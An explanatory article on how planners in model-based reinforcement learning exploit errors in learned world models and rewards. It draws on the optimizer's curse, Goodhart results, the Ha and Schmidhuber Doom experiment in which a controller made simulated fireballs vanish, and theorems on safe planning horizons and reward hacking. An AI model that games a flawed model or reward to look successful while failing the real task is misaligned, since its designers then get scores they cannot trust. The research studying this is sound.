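# Planners that exploit errors in learned simulators and world models

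## How a planner finds the errors in its model

Model exploitation is a planning failure in which a program searches a model of the world for the best course of action and chooses one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. When carried out, the plan earns less reward than the model predicted, and sometimes less than the program's original behaviour. A stronger search can do more damage than a weak one.

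Here, a model is anything that predicts the results of an action. A learned model is one fitted to data, and a simulator is one that replaces the real environment while a program trains. A planner is any procedure that uses a model to search for the actions with the highest predicted return.

### Reinforcement learning and search in a model

Most of the research comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. At each step the agent observes a state (for example, the joint angles and speeds of a walking robot), takes an action (a torque at each joint) and receives a numerical reward (the distance covered since the last step). The environment then moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later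 rewards count for less. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high expected return.

An agent can find actions that earn high reward by trial and error in the real environment, but that may take millions of steps, and real robots wear out. According to *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026), model-based reinforcement learning is attractive because the agent needs far less real experience. The agent records what happened after each action, fits a model that predicts the next state and reward, and then searches in the model, where a trial takes only computing time. A rollout is a sequence of steps predicted by the model, with each predicted state used as the starting point for the next step. The number of steps is the horizon. Every plan has a predicted return, the total reward in the model, and a true return,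 the total reward in the real environment.

One way to search is to train a policy on rollouts. The program starts with an untrained policy, usually a neural network, runs it in the model many times, and adjusts its parameters so that actions followed by high predicted rewards become more likely. After thousands of rounds, the engineers use the policy in the real environment. Each adjustment favours whatever the model scores highly, so training has much the same effect as choosing from a list of plans, without comparing them directly.

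The cross-entropy method searches over plans directly. It draws perhaps 500 action sequences at random from a bell curve, scores each with a rollout, and keeps the best 50. It then shifts and narrows the bell curve to fit those 50 and draws again. After a few rounds, the samples cluster around one plan. The agent executes only the first action of that plan, observes the new state, and starts the search again, which is called model predictive control. A similar method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), averages all the sampled plans, giving more weight to those with a higher predicted return. A setting called the temperature controls how steeply the weights rise with predicted return, and so how strongly the planner favors the highest-scoring plans.

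### Errors that the search selects

Many errors in a learned model do no harm to planning. If a model overrates all plans by the same amount, the planner still chooses the same one. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measures how much planners overrate the plans that a simulated robot executes, by subtracting the return the robot received from the return the planner had predicted. At the shortest horizon, every planner's predictions were too high by about 2. The authors had suspected that planners that follow gradients might seek out model errors more than planners that sample, but they found no evidence of this. They attribute the general optimism to the way they fitted their estimate of long-run value, which is biased high by design.

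A poor result in reality does not prove that the planner exploited errors in its model. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) describes an agent that did badly and also had low returns in the model. It had failed to solve the task even in the model, so exploitation of model errors did not explain the poor result.

The harm comes from errors that differ from plan to plan. A search for the highest predicted return favours both good plans and plans that the model overrates, and predicted return alone does not distinguish the two. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed for business decisions that even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is on average worth less than its estimate. For example, if three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with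 a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average.

Real differences between the options weaken the curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and at 0.07 when they lie three apart. (The original paper had 0.22 and 0.00, because of a mistake in the simulation, so the authors had themselves underrated the problem.)

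The more plans a planner compares, the further its chosen plan tends to fall short of the predicted return. With thirty equally good options, the average shortfall is about 2 standard deviations of the prediction error, according to a textbook example quoted in the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and planners routinely compare many more. The formulas collected in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* put the largest of 1,000 standard normal errors at about 3.2 on average. A planner with such errors, choosing among 1,000 plans whose true return is zero, will therefore predict an average return of about 3.2 for the plan it picks.

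Despite these errors, the search can still find a better plan than picking one at random. Suppose the true values of the 1,000 plans also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the errors. The estimates then have a standard deviation of about 1.41 (the square root of 2), and the highest is about 4.6. Because true values and errors contribute equally to the spread, on average half of the highest estimate comes from the plan's true value, which is about 2.3. The plan is therefore worth 2.3 less than predicted, but 2.3 more than a plan picked at random. In general, the Share of the highest estimate that comes from true value is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of the two variances. If the errors are three times as large as the real differences, the highest estimate is about 10.2 and the plan's true value is about 1.0, so the forecast is far too high but the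 plan is still better than average.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation by Bayes' rule before choosing, which pulls high estimates down. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share the same prior, this corrects the forecast but leaves the choice unchanged. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine have very noisy labels, the highest of which is 60, but each of the nine holds 45 coins. Someone who takes the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than someone who discounts the noisy labels and takes the box labeled 50.

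When an agent acts over many steps, the curse can occur at each decision. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this maximization bias and gives a small example. In the starting state, one action ends the game with a reward of 0. Another leads to a state with many possible actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that has tried each of those actions only a few times will find some with positive average rewards so far, so it may keep choosing the worse branch.

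### When more search lowers the true return

Independent normal errors make a planner overconfident, but searching harder still helps because a fixed share of each increase in the predicted score is real. The gains shrink as the search grows. The best of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.5, the best of 1,000 averages 3.2, and the best of ten billion averages only 6.4.

Searching for higher scores can stop improving the chosen plan if a few errors are very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. The work was motivated by learned rewards for language models, but the result applies to any score of this form. If the errors are thin-tailed, meaning that extreme ones become rare fast enough, the expected true value keeps rising as one accepts only higher scores, and it rises without limit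 if the true values are unbounded. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and heavier than the true values, a very high score is almost always the result of one huge error, and the expected true value falls back to that of a plan chosen without regard to score.

The true value of the chosen plan falls below the average only if the errors are linked to the true values. Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed, but when they follow a power law, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that when the errors depend on the true value, their size is not enough to determine the outcome. It includes a case in which pushing the score up drives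 the goal to its minimum.

Planners meet large errors of this harmful kind in states that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. A model trained on recordings of a robot walking has no data on what happens when the robot is upside down, so its prediction there is an extrapolation and may be wrong by any amount. The real outcome is also likely to be bad, since a robot has many more ways to fall over than to walk.

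Suppose 99 out of every 100 plans are as before, with true values and errors that both have a standard deviation of 1. The remaining plan leads to states the data doesn't cover. The model scores it at 10, but in reality it ends in a crash worth −5.

| Plans compared | Average predicted return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 7.6 | −2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | −5.0 |

The model is the same in all three rows, and it is accurate to within ordinary noise on 99% of plans. A planner that compares ten plans will usually encounter none that crash, and it will benefit from choosing among them. A planner that compares a thousand will almost certainly encounter a plan that crashes, and whenever it does, it will choose that plan.

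Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found much the same on simulated robots. Their planner mostly used the true physics, but its reward was learned from judgements of which of two short clips was better. The search started from a policy that imitates recorded demonstrations. Without any search, that policy opened a drawer every time and scored 898. With a reward fitted to 500 synthetic judgements, a gentle search scored 707 and a hard one 504. With a reward fitted to 300 human judgements, the hard search scored 216 and never opened the drawer in 20 runs. The same search with the true reward scored 1,090, so the fault lay in the learned reward.

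The usual accuracy checks did not reveal the problem. The reward fitted to human judgements agreed with 97% of the judgements that Bakshi and Bose had held back for testing. The reward fitted to 500 synthetic judgements agreed with 88%, yet its correlation with the true return was 0.07 across the plans that the planner was comparing. Bakshi and Bose prove that searching harder with an MPPI-style planner raises the expected true return of a plan sampled according to its weights if and only if predicted and true returns are positively correlated under those weights. A test on data from elsewhere does not measure that correlation.

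Unfamiliar states explain only part of the damage. With the synthetic judgements, the robot arm moved into a corner of the workspace that the data had never covered and that the learned reward rated highly. With the human judgements, it pulled at the air about 10 cm in front of the handle. Bakshi and Bose interpret this, without claiming to have proved it, as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step: the planner picks a plan that looks good by chance, then replans and picks another. On a window-opening task, however, searching harder raised the true return from 295 to between 375 and 392, even though most of the states were outside the data.

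Of the planners tested, the cross-entropy method was the most effective when it had the true reward. With learned rewards, it was the planner most affected by exploitation on the arm tasks. It never succeeded at sliding a plate, scoring 68 to 79 while the imitating policy scored 1,111. Most settings had only 10 to 20 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Many planners look only a few steps ahead and add a learned estimate of all later rewards, called a value function, which can also contain errors. Chang and colleagues gave the same search procedure to two agents whose models were about equally accurate. It improved one on nearly all tasks and made the other consistently worse. They traced the harm to the search selecting actions that the value function overrated because it had not been trained on them. Their fix was to train an ensemble of separate value functions and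 have the planner use only the lowest estimate.

Search can fail even with a perfect model. If only one of ten actions is right at each step, 1,000 random plans have a 63% chance of including the right three-step sequence, but only about a one in ten million chance of including the right ten-step sequence. A planner that fails this way never tried the right plan, so correcting the model will not help.

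### Names for the problem

Researchers have used several overlapping terms for these failures. Compounding error is the growth of small mistakes along a rollout, as each wrong prediction becomes the input for the next. Chang and colleagues cite work on it from 2014 onwards. It happens whether or not a planner is searching the model, although long rollouts give a planner more errors to exploit. Model bias is a looser term, which can mean either that a model is systematically wrong or that a policy has been fitted too closely to such a model.

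*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) compares the problem to overfitting in ordinary machine learning, where a flexible model can fit the noise in its training data and then do badly on new data. In planner overfitting, the policy fits the errors in the learned model. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) also connects the optimizer's curse to overfitting. Arumugam and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 episodes of Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft, and then trained policies of different sizes inside it. Larger policies kept scoring better in the model, but performance in the actual game declined once the policy network had more than about 250 hidden units.

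They also proved a bound that accounts for the trade-off. Planning in the wrong model loses at most the return given up by limiting the planner to a restricted set of policies, plus twice the largest gap between predicted and true return for any policy in that set. Allowing more policies reduces the loss from the restriction, but it can only widen the largest gap. Besides using smaller policies, they got better results in small artificial problems by making the planner discount the future more heavily or plan as if some of its actions would be random.

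When a planner exploits errors in its model, this is now often called model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines it as a case where two policies rank differently in the model than in reality. It credits the idea to Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and to Janner and colleagues in 2019. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned copy of a level from the video game Doom.

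## An agent trained inside a learned copy of a Doom level

In the level, called Take Cover, monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs at the agent, which can move left, move right or stay where it is. The agent earns one point for every time step it survives, up to a limit of 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The task counts as solved when an agent averages more than 750 steps over 100 games. An agent that moves at random averages 210, and the best entry on the public leaderboard had reached 820.

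Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent for this level without letting it practise in the real game, as they describe in *World Models* (2018) and a shorter conference paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). Other researchers had built learned models of games before, but many of them still trained their agents at least partly in the real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that model exploitation may be why.

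### How the predictor replaced the game

The only data came from 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random. Ha and Schmidhuber used these recordings to train an image compressor. This neural network reduces each 64-by-64-pixel frame to a code of 64 numbers and learns to rebuild the frame from it.

They then trained a predictor on the sequences of codes and actions. It is a recurrent neural network, so it carries a memory, called the hidden state, of 1,024 numbers from one step to the next. At each step the predictor takes in the current code and the agent's action, updates the hidden state, and outputs a probability distribution for the next code, along with the probability that the agent dies.

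A very small controller picks the actions. It multiplies each of the 64 numbers in the code and the 1,024 numbers in the hidden state by its own weight and adds up the results. The agent moves left if the total is low, moves right if it is high, and stays in place otherwise. The controller therefore has 1,088 adjustable weights, compared with about 1.7 million in the predictor and 4.4 million in the compressor.

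After this training, the predictor can replace Doom. The program starts from the code of a recorded opening frame. The controller picks an action, the predictor outputs a probability distribution for the next code, and the program samples one and passes it to the controller. This loop repeats, without images or the game engine, until the predicted chance of death in a step exceeds 50%.

Ha and Schmidhuber used an evolution strategy called CMA-ES to find good weights for the controller. It works much like the cross-entropy method, but it searches over full sets of weights instead of action sequences. Each round tests 64 controllers on 16 simulated games each. In a guide to reproducing the work, *world models experiments* (2018), Ha writes that 200 rounds are enough for decent results. That is about 200,000 simulated games, twenty times the number of real games used to train the model.

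### How the controller stopped the fireballs

In early experiments, the controller found two tricks that don't work in the real level. In some games, it moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing a single shot. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish.

In the Doom game engine, a fireball has a position and a speed, and it keeps flying however the agent moves. In the learned copy, the fireball exists only as a pattern in the code and the hidden state. The predictor recalculates that pattern at every step, using the agent's action as one of its inputs. If an unusual series of movements makes the predictor give a low probability to any frame with a fireball, the fireball disappears.

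The controller could also read the predictor's hidden state directly. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's entire memory instead of only the screen. The search could put weight on the numbers that track whether a monster is about to fire and keep whatever weights led to longer survival, without having to work out from the picture which movements disturbed the predictor.

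This explanation is plausible, but Ha and Schmidhuber did not test it by training a Doom controller without the hidden state. Removing the hidden state might also have made the agent worse at the real task. In a car-racing game, where they trained the controller in the real environment, it scored 906 with the hidden state and 632 without it.

The predictor learned from random games that lasted 210 steps on average, so a simulated game of 2,000 steps, almost ten times as long, also took it far beyond its training data. The rule for ending a game may have given controllers another error to exploit. An agent that runs a 10% risk of death at each of ten steps survives all ten only about 35% of the time, but under the 50% rule it always survives in the model. Ha and Schmidhuber preferred the rule because it was more stable than drawing deaths at random. They do not report whether any controller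 exploited it.

### Making the model more random

To make the model harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to it. The predictor describes the next code as a mixture of five bell curves, each with its own centre, width and probability. One curve might correspond to a monster that holds its fire and another to a monster that shoots. The amount of randomness depends on a setting called the temperature, which works as in a program for generating sketches that Ha and Eck (2017), in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, had described. (The temperature of an MPPI planner is a different setting, which leaves the model alone.)

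At a temperature of τ, the program raises the probability of each curve to the power 1/τ, rescales the results to add up to 1, and multiplies the variance of each curve by τ. A temperature of 1 leaves the predictor as it was trained. Lower values favour the most likely outcome, and near zero the predictor becomes deterministic. Suppose the predictor gives a monster a 10% chance of shooting. At a temperature of 0.50, that chance drops to 1.2%, and at 0.10 to about one in 3.5 billion. At 1.15 it rises to 13%, and at 1.30 to 16%.

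Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 games of the real level. The ± figures are standard deviations across games.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the real game | Steps survived in the model | Model's overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 193 ± 58 | 2,086 ± 140 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 196 ± 50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 868 ± 511 | 1,145 ± 690 | 277 |
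| 1.15 | 1,092 ± 556 | 918 ± 546 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 753 ± 139 | 732 ± 269 | −21 |
| Random policy | 210 ± 108 | – | – |

At a temperature of 0.10, the agent survived almost to the time limit in the model but did no better in the real game than an agent moving at random. According to Ha and Schmidhuber, the simulated monsters fail to shoot at this temperature whatever the agent does, because the model almost never draws from the curve in which a fireball appears. The controller was therefore not suppressing the fireballs. Nearly every controller gets close to the maximum score in the model, so the search does not favor one that dodges. It selects a more or less arbitrary policy, and the real score is about what such a policy would be expected to get. The results at 0.50 are almost identical, but they could come from monsters that don't shoot, a controller that stops them from shooting, or both.

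The biggest improvement comes from raising the temperature from 0.50 to 1.00, where the learned model uses the predictor's own probabilities. The controller's real score rises from 196 to 868, which is enough to solve the task, although its score in the learned model is still 277 steps higher. Raising the temperature to 1.15, which adds more randomness than the predictor had learned, increases the real score to 1,092. With 100 games at each setting, this further gain of 224 steps is about three times its standard error, so luck in the test games is unlikely to explain it. Luck in training is harder to rule out because Ha and Schmidhuber do not report how much the results vary when they train a controller again at the same temperature.

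Randomness helps because a trick like putting out fireballs depends on steering the hidden state through a particular series of values. If the next code varies more between games, the same movements no longer lead to the same state. The search scores each controller on its average over 16 games, so a trick that works only on lucky draws adds little to the score, while dodging works in many more of the games. The added randomness also makes the simulated level harder than the real one, because fireballs fly less predictably and the agent sometimes dies without any visible cause. This may be why the controller trained at 1.15 did better in the real game than in the model.

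Too much randomness makes it harder for the controller to learn. If fireballs swerve at random and deaths come without warning, a good dodge and a bad one often end the same way, so the search has trouble telling them apart. At a temperature of 1.30, the real score falls to 753, barely above the threshold for solving the task. The scores also vary much less from game to game, which Ha and Schmidhuber interpret as a less risky strategy. Raising the temperature adds noise to every prediction, including accurate ones, whereas disagreement within an ensemble of models can indicate which predictions to doubt.

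It is unclear which part of the change helped the agent. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, asked in a published report whether adding ordinary Gaussian noise to a deterministic predictor would have worked as well. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that the separate curves matter, because a monster either shoots or does not, and small disturbances around "does not shoot" would rarely produce a fireball. That fits the failure at 0.10, but they did not test the Gaussian alternative. They also changed the probabilities and the widths of the curves together. *An Interactive Musical Prediction System with Mixture Density Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes how the two can vary independently in a program that predicts a musician's gestures. Varying them separately in Doom could show whether the agent benefited from facing more fireballs or less predictable ones.

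### Repeat experiments and open questions

Other runs of the experiment support the finding that a controller can learn to dodge inside the model, though scores in the real game vary. Ha's released code uses a temperature of 1.25, and *world models experiments* reports an average of over 900 steps in the real game. The programmer zacwellmer's reimplementation, also called *World Models*, reports 849 at a temperature of 1.00, close to the original 868. The same controller scored 1,465 in the model, an overestimate of 616 steps, more than twice the original 277. This version draws deaths at random according to their predicted probability and differs in two other details of training, and any of these changes could have affected the score in the model.

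In *World Models Implementation In Chainer*, a master's project at the University of Edinburgh, Mufti's agent got only 680 steps after training at a temperature of 1.15, but he had stopped training early for lack of time. Random movement also scored higher in his setup (278 steps), so his version of the level may have been slightly easier. Each of the three repeat experiments reports results at only one temperature, so the original paper is the only evidence for the pattern across the table.

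The agent learned to survive even though the predictor could not keep track of how many monsters were in the room. The compressor reproduced the brick pattern on the walls in detail, although the bricks have no bearing on the task. Ha and Schmidhuber never trained the same controller in the real level, so there is no way to tell how much performance it lost by learning in a copy. This was also one simple game, and learned models have since become far more ambitious. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) lists examples for driving, robotics, code and simulated societies. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report an agent that learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone. The best temperature for a small predictor of a single room is little evidence of how much randomness such models would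 need.

Random play also happened to provide enough data. In a game where an agent must find a key to open a door, random recordings might never show the room behind it, and the predictor would have to generate that room without data. Another NIPS reviewer raised this problem. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose a cycle in which the trained agent plays the real game and its recordings are added to the data used to retrain both the predictor and the controller. This could correct exploits as well as fill gaps. An agent that relied on making fireballs vanish would be hit in the real game, and the predictor would have examples of what those movements lead to. In the Doom experiment they went through the cycle only once.

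The real game was available for comparing temperatures. The model's own scores would have been a poor guide, because the highest predicted return was at 0.10, which had the lowest true return, and the predictions fell steadily as the temperature rose. Choosing the temperature with the most accurate forecast would not have found the best controller either. The forecast at 1.30 was off by only 21 steps, but that controller survived 339 fewer steps than the one trained at 1.15. Each score comes from a model at a different temperature, however, so the table does not show how any one version of the model would have ranked all five controllers.

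## When an imperfect model ranks plans in the wrong order

A planner can still find the best plan using a model with inaccurate forecasts, as long as the model ranks the plans correctly. Several theorems describe how large a model's errors can be before the ranking is wrong, and why the risk is greater for longer plans.

### How far a forecast can be off

The simulation lemma bounds the gap between any policy's predicted and true return. Kearns and Singh introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) to work out how often an agent must try each action in a state before its model of that state is good enough to plan with. Later authors use a simpler version that needs four quantities.

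The discount factor, γ, is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. The effective horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter: a γ of 0.99 gives an h of 100. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, h is also the highest possible return. The transition error, δ, is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. For example, if a robot has a 10% chance of falling and the model predicts 9%, the error there is 1%. The reward error, ρ, is the most by which the model can misjudge a single reward. The lemma is then:

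gap between predicted and true return ≤ ρh + δh(h − 1)

Errors in the rewards add up step by step, so their part of the bound is proportional to the horizon. The part for transition errors grows with the square of the horizon, because a longer plan has more steps at which the model can go wrong and more reward to lose each time. In a ten-step plan with no discounting and a transition error of 1%, a wrong transition after the first step affects nine later rewards, one after the second step affects eight, and so on. The largest possible gap by this count is 1% of 9 + 8 + … + 1, or 0.45. For a plan of 100 steps it is 49.5, which is 110 times as large.

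This way of counting exaggerates the gap over long horizons. It adds another δ at every step, even after the model and reality have already parted, and the total can exceed 100% of the probability. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much probability the two still share. After t steps they share at least (1 − δ)^t, which for an error of 1% is 90% after ten steps and 37% after 100. If the model has the rewards right, the bound becomes δh(h − 1)/(1 + δ(h − 1)). With a transition error of 1%, the two versions compare as follows:

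| Effective horizon | Highest possible return | Original bound on the gap | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

No general bound can be lower than Lobel and Parr's, because they give an example that reaches it. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step but has a 1% chance per step of breaking down permanently. At an effective horizon of 100, a model that leaves out the breakdowns predicts a return of 100, while the true return is about 50.

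A planner can lose up to twice the largest gap between a policy's value in the model and its true value, since the model may underrate the best policy and overrate the one the planner chooses. At an effective horizon of 10, the planner can lose at most about 1.7 out of a possible 10. At a horizon of 100, the limit is 99.5 out of a possible 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

The lemma covers every policy, so it holds for whichever one a search selects, however extensive the search. But δ has to be the model's largest error in any state, including states the agent has never visited. Kearns and Singh dealt with this by replacing all unfamiliar states in the model with a single state that gives no reward and that the agent can't leave, so no plan could score well by going there. Their algorithm also searched separately for plans that reached this state quickly, and used them to collect the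 missing data.

### A shorter horizon for a poorer model

Because the possible damage grows so fast with the horizon, an agent with a poor model may do better by planning less far ahead than its task requires. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the discount factor that defines the task from the one the planner uses. A planner with a lower factor gives less weight to later rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, this lowers its return by at most the difference between the two effective horizons, but it also reduces the loss from model errors. The bound on the loss from model errors rises with the square of the planner's horizon and falls with the square root of the amount of data.

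It also rises with the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities, because a longer list of candidates makes the optimizer's curse worse. A planner that maximizes only the next reward has a single best policy (unless there are ties), whatever the model predicts about later states. As the discount factor approaches 1, many more policies can come out best. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can.

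Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated decision problems of this size, each with a true discount factor of 0.99. They fitted models to between 5 and 50 short recordings of random behaviour, planned in each model with eleven different discount factors, and scored the resulting policies in the true problem. The best discount factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. So the planner did best by looking two or three steps ahead, even though the tasks had an effective horizon of 100 steps. Random problems probably favour short plans, though, because they have no long sequences of actions that are rewarded only at the end.

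In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave the planner an accurate simulator but limited how much it could search. They used RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover looks for valuable rocks on a map. With few rollouts per decision, the planner evaluated each option only roughly, and looking far ahead made its choices worse. The best depth increased as the number of rollouts rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then to 100,000.

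The bound is too loose for choosing a horizon. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the random-problem experiment, found the same pattern, and calculated which horizons the bound implies for these problems. With fewer than about 50,000 samples of each action in each state, following the bound would mean ignoring the future entirely, and with more than 900,000, it would mean planning over the full horizon. In the experiments, intermediate horizons were already best with a few dozen recordings. Jiang and colleagues instead suggest cross-validation, which involves planning in a model fitted to part of the data and scoring the policy in a model fitted to the rest. This came close to the best fixed discount factor at every amount of data, although a model fitted to a small held-out set is unreliable.

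A model may also be accurate in some states and poor in others, so a single horizon may not suit them all. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) estimates how much error builds up around each state and sets the horizon accordingly. Its agents learned more efficiently than the comparison agents.

### Why some pair of policies is always reversed

The simulation lemma concerns the size of errors, while *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines when errors change the ranking of policies. It defines a model as exploitable if some policy π has a higher return than another policy π′ in reality but a lower return in the model. The model and reality have the same reward function and differ only in their transition probabilities.

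The main theorem applies to any rich enough set of policies whose true returns are not all equal. Every model reverses at least one pair of these policies unless it ranks them all in exactly their true order or gives them all the same return. Models that reverse a pair are exploitable by definition, so the new part of the result is about ties. A coarse model that rates some unequal policies the same, but not all policies, must also rank some worse policy above a better one.

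"Rich enough" means that the set contains some policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any combination, and the resulting policy will still be in the set. The proof compares the gradients of the true and predicted returns at each policy, which are the directions of change that raise each return fastest. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, some small change will raise one return and lower the other.

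Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities. The true return rises by 3 per unit of the first and by 1 per unit of the second, but the model predicts 3 and 2. It correctly predicts that raising either probability helps, and the two gradients are only about 15 degrees apart. But lowering the first probability by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.02 reduces the true return by 0.01, while the model predicts an increase of 0.01.

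Avoiding this would require the gradients to agree in direction at every policy in the set. Because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, gradients that agree in direction throughout even a small region also agree at all other policies. The model then ranks every policy correctly, which is the first exception.

Limiting the planner to good policies doesn't remove the reversals. The theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose return is within some small distance of the best, and for policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

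### The link to reward hacking

In reward hacking, the agent's reward function is a flawed stand-in for what its designers want, and a policy can score well on it while doing badly at the real goal. Skalse and colleagues (2022) defined reward hacking as a case where the stand-in and the true reward rank two policies in opposite order. In model exploitation, the error is in the predicted consequences of actions, not in the reward function.

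The earlier proof that reward hacking is unavoidable on rich policy sets does not carry over directly to errors in the transition probabilities. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, but it depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way because each step affects all later ones. The gradient argument in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works for both rewards and transition probabilities, so it includes the earlier result as a special case.

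Any reversal caused by a wrong model could also come from a wrong reward function in the true environment, but the converse is false. For example, if rewards depend only on the action and the policies ignore the state, the transition probabilities do not affect the return, so a wrong model cannot reverse the ranking of two such policies, though a wrong reward still can.

Imperfect rewards and imperfect models may also differ when the planner chooses from a finite list of policies. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues showed that there is almost always an imperfect stand-in that never reverses the order of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the same guarantee for models, with two states and three policies. One policy earns the full reward in both states, another earns it in one state, and the third never earns it. The counterexample is weak grounds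 for pessimism, because the guarantee fails only because every possible model ranks these three policies correctly, which leaves no imperfect ranking. How common reversals are on finite lists remains open.

### How long a plan can safely be

A reversal of 0.01 would rarely matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance, ε, and counts a reversal only if π beats π′ by more than ε in reality and π′ beats π by more than ε in the model. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal exists as long as the effective horizon is at most:

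H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here H is the safe horizon and δ is again the transition error. The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's bound on the gap between a policy's value in the model and its true value. If the model ranks one policy above another by more than ε, but the other is actually better by more than ε, then the model's value for at least one of them must be off by more than ε. This can't happen when the bound is at most ε, and H is the horizon at which the bound equals ε.

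With a tolerance of 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A transition error of 1% allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.01% allows 101, so the error has to be a hundred times smaller for the planner to look about ten times as far ahead.

A fixed tolerance becomes stricter as plans get longer, however. A reversal of 1 is 9% of the highest possible return at 11 steps and only 1% of it at 101. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to 10% of the highest possible return, the same bound gives a safe horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which grows much faster as the model improves:

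| Transition error | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of the highest return |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 2 |
| 1% | 11 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 33 | 112 |
| 0.01% | 101 | 1,112 |

The scale of the rewards also matters. If rewards run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a tolerance of 1 counts as 0.1 in the formula, and a 1% error allows fewer than four steps.

### From a reversed pair to a failed plan

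A planner can still choose well when its model reverses some pairs of policies. For example, the model can rank the best policy first and put thousands of poor policies below it in the wrong order. Reversals among policies that are all within 0.1 of the best true return can reduce the planner's true return by at most 0.1. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a safety concern. The theorem does not give the number of pairs a model reverses or the probability that a search ends up at one of them.

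A planner can lose more than the tolerance even when there is no large reversal. Suppose the effective horizon is 11, the transition error is 1% and the tolerance is 1, so that the guarantee against large reversals just holds. One policy never breaks the machine and has a true return of 11. Another breaks it with a probability of 2% per step and has a true return of 9.2. The model predicts a 1% risk for both and scores them at 10. If a tiny further error puts the second policy ahead, the planner loses 1.8. This is not a reversal larger than 1, because the model scores the two policies almost equally. Within the safe horizon, the planner loses at most twice the tolerance.

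A planner that stays within the safe horizon can also fail because it doesn't look far enough ahead. The guarantee covers returns discounted over 11 steps. If the task gives a reward only after 50 steps, a policy can be the best over 11 steps in both the model and reality and still fail at the task.

These results describe the worst case, which may be far from what a planner encounters. One badly modelled state is enough to raise δ to 100%, even if no sensible plan goes near it. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is then two steps. Testing the model on recorded data also cannot establish that δ is small, because the data provide little evidence about states they don't include.

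The safe-horizon and inevitability theorems cover only environments with a finite number of states and actions. When states vary continuously, as a robot's joint angles do, δ can be a poor measure of error. If a model predicts a single position for the robot's arm and is off by a millimetre, it puts all of its probability on the wrong state, so δ is 100% even though the mistake may not matter. Lobel and Parr mention other bounds that are based on the distance between the predicted and true states.

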